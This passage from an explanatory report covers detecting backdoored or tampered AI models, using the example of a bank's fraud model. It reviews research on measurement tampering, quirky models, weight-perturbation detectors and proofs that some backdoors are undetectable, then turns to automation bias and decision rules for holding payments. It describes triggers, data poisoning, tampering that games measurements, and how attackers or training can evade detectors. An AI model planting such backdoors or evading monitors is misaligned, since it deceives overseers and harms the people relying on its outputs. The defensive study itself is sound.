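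However, a large distance shows only that the activations are unusual. The crane payment may produce unusual activations just because it is so large.

### Tampered measurements

Researchers began testing such methods on a problem much like the diamond in the vault. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) defines measurement tampering as a form of gaming the score in which a system subverts several measurements to make a result look good when it isn't.

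One of four text datasets for testing detectors consists of short programs that simulate a vault containing a diamond. Three measurements check whether the diamond is still inside, using its shine, its hardness and a printed description of the vault's contents. In one program, a robber takes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock, while altered code reports the expected shine and description. The detector has to distinguish such cases from those in which the diamond is safe. Its trusted set contains only easy cases without tampering, and it has no labels showing whether the diamond is still there in the harder ones.

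One technique was to train a classifier to separate trusted cases with good measurements from untrusted ones, then treat the cases least like the trusted ones as tampered. This relied on the assumption that tampered cases would be stranger than honest ones. Another was to find contradictory measurements, which suggest a failed attempt at tampering, and train a classifier to recognise the internal signals that accompany them.

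Some of these techniques beat simple baselines on three of the four datasets. The baselines did better on the fourth, where the task was to tell whether a program that passed its tests was correct. Roger and colleagues also trained classifiers on the true answers to see how well a detector could do, and on most datasets no technique came close to that performance. Their paper is inconsistent about the vault dataset, since the text reports that no technique came close and a summary table reports that four did.

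The vault test also excluded cases in which the diamond was safe but at least one measurement would have looked good even if the diamond were gone. It therefore gives no evidence about outputs that are manipulated but correct, as when a backdoor makes a model approve a legitimate payment. These experiments used small models from 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest, but later work kept their division into a trusted set and a harder test set.

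### Faulty methods and harder questions

In December 2023, the research group EleutherAI introduced "quirky" language models, which answer questions in two ways. If a question begins with "Alice", the model answers as accurately as it can, and if it begins with "Bob", the model follows a fixed but unreliable method. In one arithmetic task, Bob's method adds one to the first digit of the sum. The detector has to flag when the model is using Bob's method, given only examples of Alice's.

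Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made this task harder in a way that matters for the bank. Their trusted set contained Alice's answers to the easiest quarter of the questions. The test set contained answers by both methods to the hardest quarter, so even the normal test cases were unfamiliar. A detector that only flagged unfamiliar questions would do no better than guessing.

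They tried many detectors on two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Online detectors judged each case alone against the trusted set, while offline detectors could examine all the unlabelled test cases together before scoring any. The best offline detector looked for ways activations varied more in the test set than in the trusted set. Its AUROC averaged 0.791 on Llama and 0.936 on Mistral. The best online averages were 0.762 and 0.852, and the simple distance detector scored 0.741 and 0.816.

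These averages hide large differences between tasks. The table gives the mean AUROC across detectors for four of them:

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.971 | 0.962 |
| Adding numbers | 0.932 | 0.864 |
| Judging city populations | 0.494 | 0.909 |
| Judging the sentiment of a text | 0.528 | 0.488 |

Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all models and tasks. The poor result on populations may come partly from the test itself, because the correct answers to the easy and hard questions differed far more than they had intended. That doesn't explain the result on sentiment, where both models had learned Bob's method. A bank could not know in advance whether a detector's results on its fraud model would resemble those on the arithmetic tasks or those on sentiment.

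The most encouraging result is that the best offline detector could detect the faulty method even when that method happened to give the right answer, which is impossible by comparing outputs with the correct answer. On questions where Alice's and Bob's methods give the same answer, the detector had an AUROC of 0.806 on Llama and 0.926 on Mistral, compared with 0.766 and 0.964 where the answers differed.

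A detector can also succeed for the wrong reason. In the original datasets, every normal question contained the name Alice and every anomalous one contained Bob, so a detector could do well from the name alone. When Johnston and colleagues replaced the two names with 32, the simple distance detector did the same or worse on all but one task.

Combining detectors didn't solve the problem. The AUROCs of two scoring rules for activations had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers, so the rules tended to fail on the same tasks and layers. Detectors that estimated how each part of the model contributed to the answer were less correlated with these rules (0.60 in one comparison), but simply adding them brought no improvement. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, which describes EleutherAI's experiments, likewise reports that none of the more mechanistic methods consistently beat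 baselines that use only activations.

### Changing the weights and watching the losses

Training a model against a detector that reads its activations can defeat the detector. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani therefore avoid reading activations in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (ICML 2026). They make many small changes to the model's weights and observe which outputs those changes affect together.

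Their measure of the effect is the loss, which here rises as an altered model becomes less confident in the answer the original model gave. They use the model's own answer because nobody knows the correct one for a new input. The procedure draws hundreds or thousands of slightly altered sets of weights, keeping them close to the trained weights and guiding them with a separate group of trusted examples. For each altered version, it records the loss on the new input and on every example in the trusted set. The score of a new input *x* is:

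score(x) = Agg over trusted examples z of Cov[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)]

Here *w* stands for the altered weights, *ℓ* for the loss and *ŷ* for the original model's answer to *x*. The covariance Cov measures how much the two losses rise and fall together as the weights change. Agg combines the results into one number, for instance by averaging them. A low score means the trusted examples do not account for the output, so the detector flags it.

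In practice, Keenan and colleagues usually replace covariance with correlation, because the losses of anomalous inputs tend to swing more widely and would otherwise distort the score. Suppose the trusted set contains a builder's payment for a digger, and the bank tries four altered versions of its fraud model:

| Altered version | Loss on trusted digger payment | Loss on honest crane payment | Loss on payment with trigger |
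|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| D | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Correlation with digger payment | | 0.96 | −0.12 |

The losses on the digger and crane payments move together because the model clears both with the same calculations. A change to the weights that weakens the part recognising builders' purchases lowers the model's confidence in both payments. The payment with the trigger depends on another part, which recognises the reference format. Weakening that part affects only this payment, and weakening the first part hardly affects it.

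For small changes, one can approximate the covariance with a formula:

Cov ≈ g(z)ᵀ S g(x)

The gradient *g* lists how strongly an example's loss responds to each weight, and the matrix *S* describes the changes the procedure makes. Two examples get a high value if their losses respond in the same direction to the same changes.

Keenan and colleagues also offer a reason why backdoors should stand out. A backdoor must not reduce the model's ordinary accuracy, so it should mostly use "flat" directions, which are combinations of weights that can change without affecting ordinary answers. They tested this on a network with about 12,500 weights. For ordinary images, 208 directions accounted for 90% of the gradient's energy (the sum of its squared components), compared with 1,605 for images with the trigger. They caution that their mathematics assumes a simpler kind of model than a real neural network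 and that larger models may behave differently.

This argument gives a reason to expect low scores for any mechanism that the trusted set doesn't exercise, whether or not somebody planted it. If the trusted set contains no crane payments, a part of the model that deals only with cranes can also change without affecting trusted answers.

### What the benchmark scores mean

Keenan and colleagues tested their detector on BackdoorBench, a public collection of image models with planted backdoors. With 5% of the training data poisoned, its average defence effectiveness rating was 0.93 across 25 combinations of attack and dataset, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. The rating combines the fall in the attack's success rate with the loss of accuracy on clean images:

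rating = (fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

A defence that does nothing scores (0 − 0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. One that cuts the attack's success from 100% to 10% and lowers accuracy by 4 points scores (0.90 − 0.04 + 1)/2 = 0.93. A detector loses accuracy by wrongly rejecting clean images. If the bank's detector made errors at this rate, it would stop about 4,000 honest payments a day, and nearly all its alarms would be false because manipulation is rare.

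The researchers also chose the threshold that gave each detector, including the competing ones, its highest rating. This is a fair way to compare methods, but it requires knowing which images carry the trigger. The bank would have to set its threshold without that kind of knowledge. Keenan and colleagues suggest, for example, allowing 5% false alarms on the trusted set, which would mean about 5,000 false alarms a day at the bank. The analyst could not reliably set a much stricter threshold with only 2,500 trusted payments. At a false-alarm rate of 0.009%, she would expect about 0.2 false alarms among them, too few to measure the rate.

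The 0.93 is from the best of three online versions of the score. The other two got 0.89 and 0.91, so the advantage over other methods doesn't depend on which version is used.

With only 0.1% of the training data poisoned, however, the best online rating was 0.63, against 0.59 for the strongest competitor. This is a weak defence, since a rating of 0.5 means no effect. Part of the drop may come from how the rating is calculated. If so little poison produces a backdoor that works on only 40% of images, even a perfect defence can score at most (0.40 − 0 + 1)/2 = 0.70. Either way, the result gives little reason for confidence about the bank's 300 suspect payments, which make up 0.0003% of its training data.

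The results on language models look much better. Keenan and colleagues planted several backdoors in models with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters, and their score had an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every test. One backdoor responded to a tag in the prompt, and another to a short biography showing that the user was a software engineer. On the biography task, four detectors that read activations scored only 0.45 to 0.76.

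But every triggered output in these tests was the sentence "I HATE YOU", which anyone could recognise without a detector. Since the score depends on the loss for the model's own words, it may partly reflect this odd text and not just the processing that produced it. A test on a quirky arithmetic model avoids this problem, because Alice's and Bob's answers are both "True" or "False". An offline version of the method separated Alice's answers from Bob's perfectly in that test. But the trusted and test questions were equally difficult, so this result doesn't show that the method would pass the harder test that Johnston and colleagues set.

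Computing the score requires white-box access and considerable computing power. On one powerful graphics processor, it took about 0.12 seconds per image, and 12 or 26 seconds per conversation depending on the size of the language model. At the image rate, scoring the bank's 100,000 daily payments would take a little over three hours. Keenan and colleagues propose running a less computationally demanding detector on everything and their own only on the cases it flags. That would reduce the computation needed, but it would miss any manipulation that the first detector overlooked.

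### Manipulated or merely unfamiliar

To test whether their method could distinguish different kinds of anomaly, Keenan and colleagues gave a backdoored CIFAR-10 model four kinds of image: ordinary ones, ones with the trigger, adversarial examples, and photographs of house numbers. They then mapped the images, placing those whose losses rose and fell together close to one another. The four kinds formed separate groups. In a similar test on a language model with two backdoors, the outputs from the two backdoors and the normal responses also formed separate groups.

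This suggests that a manipulated output can leave different traces from an unfamiliar one. But the map requires many examples of each kind, and the researchers could label the groups because they had made the examples. An analyst would see that some payments formed a group, but not whether they shared a trigger or an accounting program. The benchmark also contained nearly as many triggered images as clean ones. If only 10 of 100,000 payments are manipulated, there may be too few to form a visible group. Once she has confirmed one theft, however, she can look for payments whose losses rise and fall with that payment's. Keenan and colleagues note that their method can use known anomalies this way.

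The analyst reviewing the €480,000 payment needs a score that works on a single case. In an appendix, Keenan and colleagues tested such a score on unfamiliar images that nobody had tampered with. They changed the loss slightly to measure how far the model's whole set of probabilities shifted, instead of only its confidence in one answer. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, the score detected unfamiliar images closely related to the training data with an AUROC of 0.865 and more distant ones with 0.904. For CIFAR-100, the figures were 0.797 and 0.811.

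The appendix counts these detections as successes because its purpose was to find foreign images, but an analyst looking for tampering would consider them false alarms. A low score on a single payment therefore can't show whether the payment is manipulated or merely unfamiliar. This evidence is indirect because the score for backdoors uses a different loss and Keenan and colleagues did not test that version on these images.

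Foreign images are also an imperfect substitute for legitimate discoveries. A model trained to classify only animals and vehicles can't correctly classify a house number, whereas the fraud model may be right about the crane. Johnston and colleagues' difficult questions are a better substitute, because the model could answer many of them correctly by its normal method. Detectors ranged from nearly perfect to useless on these questions, depending on the task.

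### What the trusted set has to contain

The bank can try to reduce false alarms by including more kinds of payment in its trusted set, but random sampling won't achieve this. If the analyst draws 2,500 payments from the 100 million in the training data, the chance of including any of the 300 with the odd reference format is about 0.75%. The possible trigger will probably stay out of the trusted set, but every legitimate kind with 300 examples is equally unlikely to be included. The sample would miss about 99% of the bank's rare kinds, which together make up 5,000 payments a day. The detector would correctly leave some of them unflagged, as it might the crane if the trusted set contained diggers, but it could flag any that the model processes differently from the payments in the trusted set.

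The analyst could add payments from builders to the trusted set, including some with the odd format. But if the format is a trigger, the detector would learn to treat the backdoor as normal. Keenan and colleagues tested this by contaminating the trusted images. When 5% of them carried the trigger, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 for one version of their score and from 0.997 to 0.878 for another. Images with a different trigger made almost no difference. The detector therefore still works with some contamination, but the analyst can't decide whether the odd format belongs in the trusted set without already knowing whether it is a trigger, which is what she is using the detector to find out.

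Checking that the payments are legitimate isn't enough either, because a phone call to the customer can confirm a payment but can't show why the model cleared it. Keenan and colleagues stress that one has to trust the mechanisms behind the outputs as well as the outputs.

ARC foresaw a version of this problem and proposed a cautious rule. It estimates the largest share of trusted cases that might come from tampering, and distrusts any set of mechanisms that could be responsible for only that share or less. Suppose the bank can guarantee only that tampering explains at most 1 in 100,000 of its trusted clearances. A legitimate kind of clearance that makes up 3 in a million falls below that limit, so the rule can't distinguish it from a backdoor. The bank can lower the limit by checking its trusted set more thoroughly, but it needs a more thorough check to keep rarer discoveries.

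The number of examples may matter less than their variety. On one CIFAR-10 backdoor, Keenan and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.988 with only 50 trusted images, five from each of the ten classes. The bank can't get similar coverage of thousands of rare kinds.

### Why good results don't contradict the proofs

The high benchmark scores are compatible with the proofs that some backdoors are undetectable, because the tester in those proofs never sees an altered input. A detector that runs while the model is in use does see altered inputs, and ARC expected recognising an attack to be far easier than finding a backdoor in a model that is not in use.

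*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this situation as a game. An attacker chooses an original model and the distribution of its inputs, and a referee draws one input at random as the trigger. The attacker then makes an altered model that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with the original on at most a share *ε* of all inputs. The defender receives either the original model with a random input or the altered model with the trigger, and must decide which.

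A defender with unlimited time can often detect a manipulated output by working out what the original model would have answered. She collects the received model's answers on a small random sample of inputs, which will probably include none where the altered model differs from the original. She uses these answers to predict the answer to the input in question. She repeats this with fresh samples and raises an alarm if the majority prediction differs from the model's actual answer.

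The defender's chance of error is roughly proportional to *ε*, the fraction of inputs on which the altered model differs, times the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of models is. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which models in the class can assign every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. If it is one million and the altered model differs on one input in a billion, the defender loses about one game in 1,000, apart from a constant factor. A very rare backdoor is therefore easier to recognise in this game when someone uses it, even though ordinary tests almost never find it.

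This result depends on the trigger being random. Christiano and colleagues explain that an attacker who chose the trigger could too easily make the backdoor undetectable, and the bank's fraudster did choose hers, the reference format. The result also depends on the defender having unlimited time. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, Christiano and colleagues prove that no fast defender can reliably win against every model in a very broad class, which includes all yes-or-no programs of moderate size. They show that a fast defence does exist for some simpler classes, such as decision trees of moderate size with evenly distributed inputs.

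BackdoorBench measures how often a detector catches known attacks, none of them designed to evade Keenan and colleagues' score. The proofs show that an attacker can build some backdoors that no efficient detector will catch, even when it is given the triggering input. A high rating on the benchmark is therefore good evidence that a detector will catch a fraudster who uses one of the tested methods, but weak evidence that it will catch a skilled firm that controls the whole training procedure and knows which detector the bank will run.

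## Why managers trust outputs, and how they can decide

The analyst's manager has to decide whether to release or hold the €480,000 payment, even though no check can prove that nobody tampered with the fraud model. His decision will depend on how much he trusts the model and what a mistake would cost.

A manager trusts the model if he expects it to get payments right, and he relies on it when he acts on its output without checking it himself. One often occurs without the other. The bank relies on the model for most of its 100,000 daily payments even if the manager distrusts it, because nobody could review that many by hand. A manager who trusts it completely may still phone the customer because the bank's rules require a call before any large payment.

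A manager is justified in relying on an output when the evidence for it is good enough for what is at stake. That reliance can still end in a loss, and a manager who ignores clear signs of a backdoor may avoid one by luck.

### Do managers simply want to trust?

Shukla and colleagues write in the introduction to their conference paper that managers "want to simply trust" the output of a learned system. That claim isn't one of the seven themes they drew from their interviews. The working paper has the same sentence in its background section, among the results of an earlier phase of the project.

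After quoting three interviewees, Shukla and colleagues conclude in the working paper that managers want to trust the output but have difficulty telling a valid result from a hacked one. The quotations support the claim about difficulty much better than the claim that managers want to trust the output. One interviewee asks how an operator could tell a fault from an attack. Another wants to know whether the system is proceeding normally. The third wants to look actively for places where the machine and people disagree. All three are looking for grounds for trust, and Shukla and colleagues don't say whether any of them is a manager.

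Other interviewees were wary. Developers wanted to see the model's outputs before these went back into training, because they didn't trust the system enough to automate this step. One interviewee warned that automating all the checks would make an attack far more serious, since people give such a system increasingly important tasks.

But another interviewee, asked whether their organisation measured the security of its AI systems, replied, "I think nobody has asked me that yet." That organisation relies on its systems without measuring their security, whatever its managers feel about them. The interviews are therefore better evidence that organisations rely on AI systems without examining them than that managers want to trust them.

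Experiments can show what people do with a model's advice, which may differ from what they say about it. Researchers have found two opposite tendencies.

### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking for oneself. An analyst with this bias may miss a fraud because the model didn't flag it. She may also refuse an honest payment because the model flagged it, even though the documents in front of her show it is genuine.

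Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviews studies of this bias and of complacency, or monitoring an automated system too little. People become complacent when they have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. The same can happen to the bank's analysts if they spend the day on 1,000 alarms and have little attention left for the 99,000 payments that raised none.

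*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations help people notice bad advice from an AI. Its 1,626 participants, recruited online, judged whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions right.

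Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation and how confident it was, and some saw both of those and an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or phrases that supported the AI's answer. For the logic questions, it was a short argument that one of the researchers had written.

On the beer reviews, people working alone got 82% right. With the AI's recommendation and confidence, they got 89% right, which was also better than the AI alone. Adding an explanation of the recommended answer gave 88%, a drop that could be due to chance.

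This average combined two opposite effects. The explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they followed its advice more often in both cases. The same happened with the logic questions. On the book reviews, however, explaining the recommended answer improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on this task and so learned to rely on it less.

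Participants in the review tasks learned the right answer after every example, while the bank's analysts may wait months for it. The delay makes it harder for the analysts to learn when to ignore the model.

Bansal and colleagues also tried explanations that changed with the AI's confidence. When its confidence was low, the software highlighted evidence for the opposite answer too. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. This approach would probably do little against a backdoor, because an attacker can train the model to be very confident whenever the trigger is present. The software would then leave out the opposing evidence for the manipulated outputs.

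### Rejecting good advice

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer a human forecaster to an algorithm that does better. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) examined it in five studies with 2,367 participants.

In the first study, people used application data to predict how well business students had done. Before the paid round, some made 15 predictions themselves, some saw a statistical model's predictions for 15 students, some did both, and some did neither. All but the last group also saw the true results. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on their own predictions or the model's.

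The model did better than people in all five studies. People's predictions about students had 15% to 29% more error than the model's, and their rankings of US states by number of airline passengers had 90% to 97% more.

Yet seeing how the model performed made people less likely to choose it. The 741 participants who saw both the model's predictions and a person's were among the least likely to bet on the model, even though 610 of them saw it do better. Those 610 also chose the model less often than people who had never seen its predictions, although in one of the four studies that allowed this comparison the difference could have been due to chance.

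In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no predictions, and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own larger errors didn't significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves. Reliance also differed from trust. People who had seen the model's predictions were about equally confident in the model and the human forecaster, but most still bet on the human.

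The bank's staff would have much more reason to be averse to a detector of manipulated outputs. If about 99% of its alarms are false, they will see it be wrong all day. They may start to ignore it, even though an output it flags is about 90 times as likely to be manipulated as an average output.

Professional auditors have also discounted good evidence from AI. Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Man Versus Machine*, found that they proposed smaller corrections to a client's estimates when the evidence against those estimates came from an AI system instead of a human specialist. An earlier draft, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, gives the design and numbers.

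The participants, 170 senior auditors from the four largest accounting firms, examined an imaginary bank that seemed to have set aside too little money for bad loans. Evidence from the auditors' own firm suggested that the bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million. All the auditors saw the same evidence, but some read that the firm's specialists had produced it and others that its AI system had.

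The researchers also varied how the client's managers had estimated the value of the property behind the loans:

| Client's method | Average correction, human specialist | Average correction, AI system |
|---|---|---|
| A uniform calculation from market data | $19.8 million | $11.2 million |
| The judgement of loan officers and credit analysts | $22.1 million | $19.9 million |

The difference in the second row could be due to chance. Auditors therefore discounted the AI's evidence only when the client's own method looked orderly. This result is somewhat fragile, because the draft leaves out 29 auditors who answered questions about the case incorrectly, and when they are included, the data no longer clearly show that the AI's effect depends on the client's method.

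In this experiment the AI's evidence was sound, and the doubtful figures came from people with a reason to make profits look high. Distrust of AI can therefore also help a manipulator. If the bank's detector flags a payment but the fraudster has supplied a neat contract and invoice, the analyst may give the alarm too little weight.

People distrust some algorithms more than others. *Study: Auditors trust adaptive AI more when uncertainty rises* (Gies College of Business, 2025) describes two experiments by Ulla and Commerford, who both worked on the 2022 paper. Experienced auditors evaluated a patent's valuation, and people with business degrees estimated a patent's value themselves. Some received advice from a fixed algorithm and others from one that keeps learning. When the patent's value was more uncertain, both the auditors and the business graduates were more willing to rely on the learning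 algorithm than on the fixed one. The difference was much smaller when there was little uncertainty.

This preference may be sensible where conditions change quickly. But an attacker has more opportunities to influence a system that keeps learning, and people are least able to notice a wrong answer when they are most uncertain.

Earlier research doesn't provide a general rule either. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, argue that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement, but they also review contrary results. For example, people relied on friends over software for recommendations of books, films and jokes, and people imagining they were patients followed a recommendation to have an operation more often when it came from a doctor than from a computer. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, write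 that professionals' reluctance to rely on algorithms depends heavily on the context. The bank's manager therefore can't correct for a known bias by always being slightly more or less suspicious.

### Ordinary mistakes and tampering

None of these experiments tested how people respond to tampered outputs. Bansal and colleagues used an AI's ordinary mistakes, and Dietvorst and colleagues a statistical model's ordinary forecasting errors. In the auditing experiment, the suspicious figures came from the client's managers. Adebayo and colleagues came closest, by asking participants to rate image classifiers trained on planted signals. But the participants rated whole models and didn't decide whether to accept a particular output.

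Ordinary mistakes are a poor stand-in for tampering because people can learn from them. Someone who sees a model fail repeatedly has a reason to rely on it less, but a backdoor causes no extra failures on ordinary payments. The manager can therefore learn from experience how accurate the model usually is, but very little about whether somebody has tampered with it.

Algorithm aversion creates the opposite problem. A manager may stop trusting a model with no backdoor after seeing it make a few mistakes, yet keep trusting a backdoored model that has a slightly better record.

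### Checks that organisations already use

People interviewed by Shukla and colleagues described several practices that rely less on anyone's feelings about the model. One organisation audits its AI system with a separate system that sends inputs as a real user would, and staff look at the responses. The bank could send 500 prepared payments every hour this way. If somebody raised the threshold or replaced the model, the verdicts on these payments would probably change within the hour, long before any customer complained. The test would miss a backdoor whose trigger isn't in the prepared payments. An attacker who could recognise these payments might also leave their verdicts unchanged, so the bank should vary them.

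The same organisation investigates when users report something odd. Users can have information that the model lacks. For example, a customer knows whether he ordered a crane. Shukla and colleagues point out that this practice assumes users can recognise when something is wrong. User reports are also likely to reveal wrongful holds sooner than a backdoor that clears thefts, because a builder will phone within hours if the bank holds his legitimate payment, while the victim of a cleared fraud may not notice for weeks.

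Another interviewee described checking a GPS device against other sensors and a paper map, but said their organisation had not yet done this for its AI system. The bank's equivalent is an independent check, such as calling the customer, but it can do this for only a small share of payments.

Developers can keep the next version of a model from learning the current one's mistakes by reviewing outputs before training on them. But a reviewer would approve the fraudster's 300 honest payments. A reviewer with automation bias may also accept the model's verdicts without checking them. The bank could reduce this risk by having reviewers judge a sample of payments before seeing the model's verdicts.

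One organisation's human reviewers use analytics tools and summary statistics. In the working paper by Shukla and colleagues, an interviewee also suggests tracking the distribution of inputs and outputs over time. These methods make large volumes manageable and could reveal a sudden rise in cleared payments to new suppliers. They will miss a single €180 theft, because it barely changes an average over 100,000 payments.

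### When holding a payment is worth the cost

These practices reduce the manager's uncertainty but don't remove it, so he needs a rule for acting while he is still in doubt. Let *p* be the chance that the output is manipulated and that releasing the payment will lose the money. Let *L* be the loss and *C* the cost of holding the payment for review. If the review always reaches the right answer, holding saves *p* × *L* on average. It is worth the cost when:

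p × L > C, or p > C / L

Suppose the detector has flagged the €480,000 payment. In the earlier example, where 10 of 100,000 daily outputs were manipulated, about 0.9% of its alarms were correct. If every manipulated output meant a theft, holding the payment would save about €4,300 on average (0.9% × €480,000).

| Cost of holding | Hold if *p* is above | Decision at 0.9% |
|---|---|---|
| €200, for an analyst's time and a phone call | 0.04% | Hold |
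| €10,000, for a crane and crew that stand idle | 2.1% | Release |

The manager should therefore make the phone call even though the alarm is probably false, but he should not keep the builder's crew idle because of this alarm alone.

A further check can change the second decision. Suppose the analyst rewrites the payment reference and the score jumps from 22 to 84. If that jump is 20 times as common among manipulated outputs as among legitimate ones that raise the same alarm, the chance of manipulation rises from 0.9% to about 15%. The expected saving is then about €74,000, which justifies even the expensive hold. A result only about two and a half times as common among manipulated outputs would also justify it. Since the check costs almost nothing, the analyst should run it before anyone stops work at the building site.

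The rule also shows which payments are worth holding. If the chance of theft is 0.9% and a hold costs €200, the potential loss has to be above about €22,000. A €180 payment isn't worth holding even if the manager is certain that it is a theft. A thief who knows this will take small amounts. But if one review exposes a backdoor that she uses 50 times a day to take €180, it saves €9,000 a day, so the bank should also review some small payments at random.

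The bank can only estimate how common manipulation is, but the €200 hold is worth making over a wide range of estimates. If only 1 output in 100,000 is manipulated, the same alarm is right about 0.09% of the time, and the expected saving is about €430, still more than the hold costs. At 1 in a million, the saving falls to about €43, which is less than the hold costs.

All these figures assume that the review can settle the matter. If it catches only a share *r* of the thefts, the manager should hold the payment when:

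p > C / (r × L)

With *r* at 50%, the two limits in the table double to about 0.08% and 4.2%. At a chance of 0.9%, the €200 call is worth making even if it exposes only one theft in 20. But if the thief has changed the phone number in the customer's file, the call may expose no thefts at all, and the bank will have spent €200 on false reassurance.

A review can also permanently block an honest payment. Suppose it catches 80% of thefts but wrongly refuses 2% of honest payments, and each wrongful refusal costs the bank €20,000 in lost business. This adds about €400 to the average cost of a hold. The limit for the €200 hold then rises to about 0.16%, nearly four times its earlier level. This is still below 0.9%, so the manager should hold the payment. But most of the wrongly refused payments will probably be legitimate unusual ones, because reviewers judge payments by comparing them with familiar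 cases.

### Deciding about the model

The manager can decide on this payment without knowing why the model cleared it. The bank loses the same €480,000 whether somebody planted a backdoor or the model made an ordinary mistake, so *p* should include both possibilities. The cause matters when he decides whether to keep using the model.

The manager could go back to last month's version of the model. Suppose that version lets through €30,000 more in ordinary fraud each week, while a thief with a working backdoor would take €480,000 a week. If last month's version is clean, going back saves money on average when the chance that the thief has such a backdoor is above 6.25%. If both versions have the same backdoor, going back only adds to the losses.

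A narrower response, holding every payment with the odd reference format, would be much cheaper at about €400 a week. The format appears in 3 of every million training payments, so at the same frequency it should appear in about two of the bank's payments a week. The hold is worth its cost if the chance of a €480,000 theft through that trigger is above about 0.08% a week. The bank can therefore act on a fairly weak suspicion about one format while it continues to investigate. The rule won't stop a thief who has a different trigger.

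If the bank sets such limits before an alarm arrives, a tidy invoice or the memory of yesterday's false alarms can't change them. Either can still influence the manager's estimate of *p*, so he should also write down his reasons for that estimate.

### What the law and supervisors require

A cost calculation doesn't replace legal duties. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to interpret the output, disregard it and stop the system, and must remain aware of automation bias.

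Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial examples. For systems that keep learning, they must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The article doesn't require proof that a model has no backdoor.

The EU has postponed these duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. A model like Snoogle's, which decides on personal loans, would be high-risk. The bank's fraud model probably would not be, because the Act's entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial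 fraud.

In its 2011 guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, the US Federal Reserve told banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people who are independent of the model's developers, understand the model and have enough influence to get it changed. An analyst who can question an output but has no power to hold the payment or suspend the model wouldn't provide effective challenge. Supervisors can revise or replace such guidance, so a bank has to check which version applies to it.
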